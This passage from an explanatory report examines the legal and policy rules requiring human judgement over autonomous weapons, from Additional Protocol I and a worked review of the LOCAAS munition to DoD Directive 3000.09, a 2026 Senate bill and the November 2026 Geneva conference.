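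Responsibility has had the most practical influence of the four. Deveraux proposes formal investigations of unintended attacks and perhaps a shared database of mishaps, like the one the military keeps for aviation. This would answer part of Sparrow's objection if investigators could find out what happened. In the battalion that shot down Lieutenant White, none of the recorders was working. Canning, writing earlier than Deveraux, asked for every armed machine to record its sensor data before and during an attack.

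## What did law and official policy require of human operators?

Investigators can hold someone responsible for a mistaken attack only if that person had a duty to prevent it. In 2005 no treaty specifically covered autonomous weapons, but the law of war still applied to them because it governs every attack in an armed conflict, whatever the weapon. Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. The United States never ratified it but accepts its central rules on attacks as customary law, which binds all states.

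### What an attacker had to do

- **Distinction:** attackers may aim only at combatants and military objects.
- **Proportionality:** the civilian harm they expect must not be excessive for the military advantage they expect.
- **Precautions:** people who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to check that the target is military, choose weapons and tactics that limit civilian harm, and call the attack off if the target turns out to be civilian.

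None of these rules requires a person to approve each shot. But the rules apply to people, not weapons, so someone who launches a weapon that will pick its own target has to make the required judgements beforehand, about everything the weapon can be expected to attack. A Harpy crew, for example, could check before launch that the enemy had radars in the area and that no friendly or civilian radar there resembled an entry in the drone's library.

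It's unclear how much one such judgement can cover. The Protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary. If a commander's release of four search munitions counts as one attack, he judges once. If each munition's strike is a separate attack, someone arguably has to judge each one, which nobody can do after launch without a data link.

The duty to call off an attack requires only what is feasible, and a crew can't recall a weapon it has no link to. But if the crew also had a recallable weapon that would have worked just as well, choosing the one it couldn't recall might itself be a failure to take precautions.

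### A legal review of LOCAAS

Article 36 of the Protocol requires each member state to determine whether a new weapon's use would be illegal "in some or all circumstances". The United States had its own rule, dating from 1974. A Pentagon directive of May 2003 required an authorised lawyer to review any weapon before the department bought it, and the department's 2006 law-of-war directive supported this requirement. Governments rarely published their reviews, so outsiders could seldom check them.

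Suppose a lawyer had reviewed LOCAAS, the American search munition, in a version without an operator link. She would probably have considered three points:

1. **Does a treaty ban this kind of weapon?** No treaty of the time did.
2. **Does it cause needless suffering?** Probably not, since its slugs and fragments wound people much as other munitions do.
3. **Can its users direct it at a military target?** This depends on where they use it.

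The table illustrates the third point with the earlier example, in which a munition searches 50 square kilometres of desert for a Scud launcher. It makes one false attack per 100 square kilometres on average, and has an 80% chance of recognising the launcher and an 80% chance of destroying it. In the town, the false-attack rate is 100 times higher. Half of the false attacks in the desert and all of those in the town are also assumed to kill three civilians in a vehicle.

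| Where the munition searches | Destroys the launcher | Makes a false attack | Expected civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desert, launcher certainly there | 50% | 25% | 0.4 |
| Desert, even chance that it is there | 25% | 32% | 0.5 |
| Desert, launcher gone | 0% | 39% | 0.6 |
| Town, launcher certainly there | 1% | 98% | 3 |

In the town, the munition would almost always attack a civilian vehicle, so releasing it there would not count as directing it at the launcher. In the desert, an even chance of destroying a launcher might well justify the risk, since one Scud killed 28 soldiers at Dhahran. A sensible review would have approved LOCAAS for use in open desert soon after a confirmed launch and prohibited its use in towns. The commander would still have had to judge proportionality before each release.

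The approval would have been only as reliable as the estimate of the false-attack rate. Before signing, the lawyer should have asked for the test flights covering 300 square kilometres without a false alarm, and for new tests whenever engineers changed the software.

### The landmine treaty

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty came closest to requiring a person's approval for an attack. It bans mines designed to explode from the presence, proximity or contact of a person. Members may keep an explosive charge that a soldier sets off by wire after seeing who is in front of it, but they may not fit the same charge with a tripwire. A banned mine would remain illegal even if it had sensors that could tell a soldier from a child.

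The 1997 mine ban treaty covers only munitions placed under, on or near the ground or another surface. LOCAAS flew, and South Korea's sentry gun fired bullets, so neither was a mine. The treaty also does not ban anti-vehicle mines. The United States, Russia, China and both Koreas never joined it. The closest rule for CAPTOR was a 1907 convention requiring torpedoes to become harmless if they miss.

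### Was there a general American rule before 2012?

American documents from 2000 to 2009 mostly addressed human approval one weapon or one war at a time. The rules-of-engagement card that ground troops carried in Iraq in 2003 required "positive identification", meaning reasonable certainty that a target was lawful. Patriot crews had their own rules on self-defence, and Aegis officers decided what their doctrine statements would allow the ship to fire at.

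Two planning documents from 2009 went further, but they were forecasts and prohibited nothing. The Pentagon's roadmap for unmanned systems predicted that people would keep the decision to fire for a long time, until officials had resolved the legal and safety problems. The Air Force's plan predicted that operators would move from in the loop to on the loop, and left political and military leaders to settle whether machines could make lethal decisions.

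The Pentagon probably had no general rule in the early 2000s requiring human approval to fire. When it issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, the Federation of American Scientists described the directive as establishing the department's policy. The 2012 text names no earlier policy that it replaces, whereas the 2023 version expressly cancels the 2012 one. A blanket requirement would also have conflicted with the automatic modes of Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot, which the services had openly accepted. A classified rule might have existed, but it would have needed exceptions for all three systems.

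### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person in the loop, although many people believe it does. The Congressional Research Service explains that this judgment can concern how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and does not have to include manual control. In a 2018 paper, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term with no fixed level for every situation. An officer who launches a weapon like Harpy after confirming where the enemy's radars are might therefore satisfy the directive, even though nobody approves the particular strike.

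The directive also does not ban any type of weapon, as a Pentagon official told Breaking Defense (2023) when the revision appeared. For most autonomous weapons, it requires three senior officials to give approval before formal development and three before the weapon enters service. The department's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the research chief for the first and the acquisition chief for the second. They must verify, among other things, that the weapon will finish its attacks within the time and area its users intend and, if it can't, will stop or ask an operator. They must also see a legal review.

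Some weapons don't need this senior review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons.
- Supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles or, since 2023, drones against sudden or massed attacks, if they select only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment.
- Autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as jammers.

Patriot would qualify for the base-defence exemption. An aircraft counts as equipment even with a crew inside, so senior officials would not have had to review the automatic mode that may have been on when the Tornado was shot down. Exempt weapons must still meet the rules on testing, training and displays. Since 2023, displays have had to show clearly which actions the operator must take and which the system will take by itself. If Hawley's account of the F/A-18 is right, the tactical director needed this information when he ordered the launchers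 to ready.

Under the Department of Defense's 2023 definitions, an operator who tells a weapon to search for a type of target has not selected its targets. The definitions state that a particular model of tank, for example, is not a "specific target group". LOCAAS would therefore need senior approval if an operator told it to look for Scud launchers. A sentry gun that fired at people by itself would also need approval, but CAPTOR would not, because it is a mine.

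The 2023 revision kept this structure but changed several details.

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised defensive weapons exempt from senior review | Could not select people as targets | May select only equipment |
| Supervised weapons that defend unmanned vehicles | Needed senior review | Exempt, if they select only equipment |
| Armed drone that loses its link | Semi-autonomous weapons on it must not pick new targets | No separate clause |
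| Limits that a weapon's attacks must respect | Time | Time, area and other constraints |
| Urgent waiver of senior review | Could not waive the legal review | No such exception in the waiver clause |

Zachary Kallenborn, an analyst of drone warfare, told Breaking Defense that the new exemption made it easier to develop an armed robot dog, since a weapon that protects the robot can avoid senior review. The other changes probably matter less than they seem to. A drone meant to pick new targets after it loses its link has an autonomous mode, so it needs senior review anyway. The 2023 text also still requires legal reviews of all these weapons, even if senior review is waived.

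The more serious weakness is that the directive gives no test for what counts as "appropriate". According to Just Security, the American mission to the United Nations defended this flexibility in 2016, arguing that the right level of judgement depends on where and how forces use a weapon. That is reasonable, since a ship's gun with seconds to fire needs different rules from a drone with hours to search. But an outsider can hardly ever show that the Pentagon has broken such a standard. Congress has added some scrutiny by requiring the Pentagon to report changes to the directive within 30 days, notify Congress of waivers, and submit a yearly report until 2029 on the autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed.

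### The revision ordered in June 2026

In May 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, told senators that the directive "absolutely needs updating". The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War* reports that he cited enemy capabilities and lessons from the war in Iran. On 5 June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the department to issue a revised directive within 90 days and review it every year.

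The deadline passed on 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have announced a revised directive by late November, though it may have issued one without publishing it. In April it approved a new targeting doctrine without publishing it, which Bloomberg uncovered. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carried the Bloomberg report, the doctrine describes future systems in which AI starts actions and people monitor them, and suggests that American forces may need completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official responded that a person is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions", which may describe current practice but which the directive doesn't guarantee.

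Critics disagree about how to revise the directive. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes expanding the definition of an autonomous weapon to include software that combines sensor data and selects targets. The current directive applies only to weapons, so a program that only recommended targets to an officer could fall outside it. Just Security favors keeping the definitions but clarifying them. It warns that in its example of the scattered tanks, the commander's responsibility for an unlawful attack would be unclear.

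The department has also tried to speed up weapons reviews. A 2026 memorandum on counter-drone weapons, described in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, calls for legal reviews generally within 10 days after the lawyers receive the necessary information. That may be plenty of time for a familiar jammer, but for software that selects targets, the hard part is producing the test data, which must be done before the 10 days begin.

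### The Senate's attempt to write a rule

Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona proposed writing some of the requirements into law. His bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, would bar the Pentagon from fielding a weapon that can select and attack targets without human supervision until the Pentagon's director of operational testing had certified it. A separate team would first have to try to jam, deceive and manipulate the weapon.

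Several provisions address problems already visible in 2003. Operators would have to practise identifying targets manually to keep the skill needed to overrule a computer. Weapons would have to record their targeting data and the operators' actions, and the Pentagon would keep a database of accidents and near misses.

The bill would not require a person in the loop either. A commander would have to be able to supervise, intervene in or end an attack, but only "when appropriate given system design". The Pentagon could argue that no such ability is appropriate for a weapon designed to fly without a communications link. If that argument succeeded, the weakest requirements would apply to the weapons that are hardest to stop. The bill also states that it does not prohibit supervised weapons that intercept incoming threats.

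Senator Kelly added a provision on human authority over lethal force to the annual defence bill (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). The Senate Armed Services Committee approved the bill 18 to 9 on 12 June (MeriTalk, *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*). On 14 July a vote to begin debate in the full Senate failed, 50 to 46, mostly because of disputes over Iran and the bill's cost. Eight days later the House passed its own version, which included a programme for reporting AI incidents (MeriTalk, *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*).

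National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* shows that the final text was still unsettled in early October. The Senate's version would also create a military command for robots and autonomous systems. Many senators therefore seem to want more of these weapons and more rules for them.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines, incendiary devices and blinding lasers. Its members began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014. Their expert group eventually agreed on possible elements of an international instrument, but not on whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

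The convention's review conference ended early on 21 November 2026. It gave the experts two more years to elaborate an instrument and recommend its legal status. Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", so the members settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The main positions were:

- **The United States** opposed a binding text. It has argued since 2018 that automated targeting can make attacks more accurate and spare civilians.
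- **Russia** also opposed one, and has long maintained that existing law is sufficient.
- **Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama** proposed formal negotiations on a binding treaty. About 100 countries supported binding rules, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which lists Israel among the opponents.
- **The International Committee of the Red Cross** wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and restricts the rest. It called the conference a missed opportunity.

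Campaigners had asked for much faster progress. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, still considered the result a "significant achievement". According to Anews, she told reporters that a binding instrument remained possible.

The law of war already covers these weapons, as the opponents say, and would forbid using LOCAAS over the town in the table, for example. But each government applies the law to its own weapons, usually in secret, and a commander can always argue that a particular attack was proportionate. Compliance with a ban on weapons that target people would be easier to check, much as the landmine treaty is easier to apply than a general duty to lay mines carefully. The Red Cross's proposal would make an automatic sentry gun illegal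 however well it recognised soldiers, but would probably let Phalanx stay in service with limits on its use.

The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a protocol in 2028 as well. In October, 163 states backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, but that vote doesn't bind the convention. Supporters could negotiate elsewhere, as supporters of a landmine ban did after the convention's 1996 protocol fell short of one. They got a strong treaty within about a year, without the largest military powers. Even so, American forces reportedly laid no anti-personnel mines in Iraq in 2003, which suggests that such a treaty can influence countries outside it. But several of Russia's neighbours have recently left the landmine treaty because they fear an invasion, and governments that felt as threatened might also be reluctant to give up autonomous weapons.
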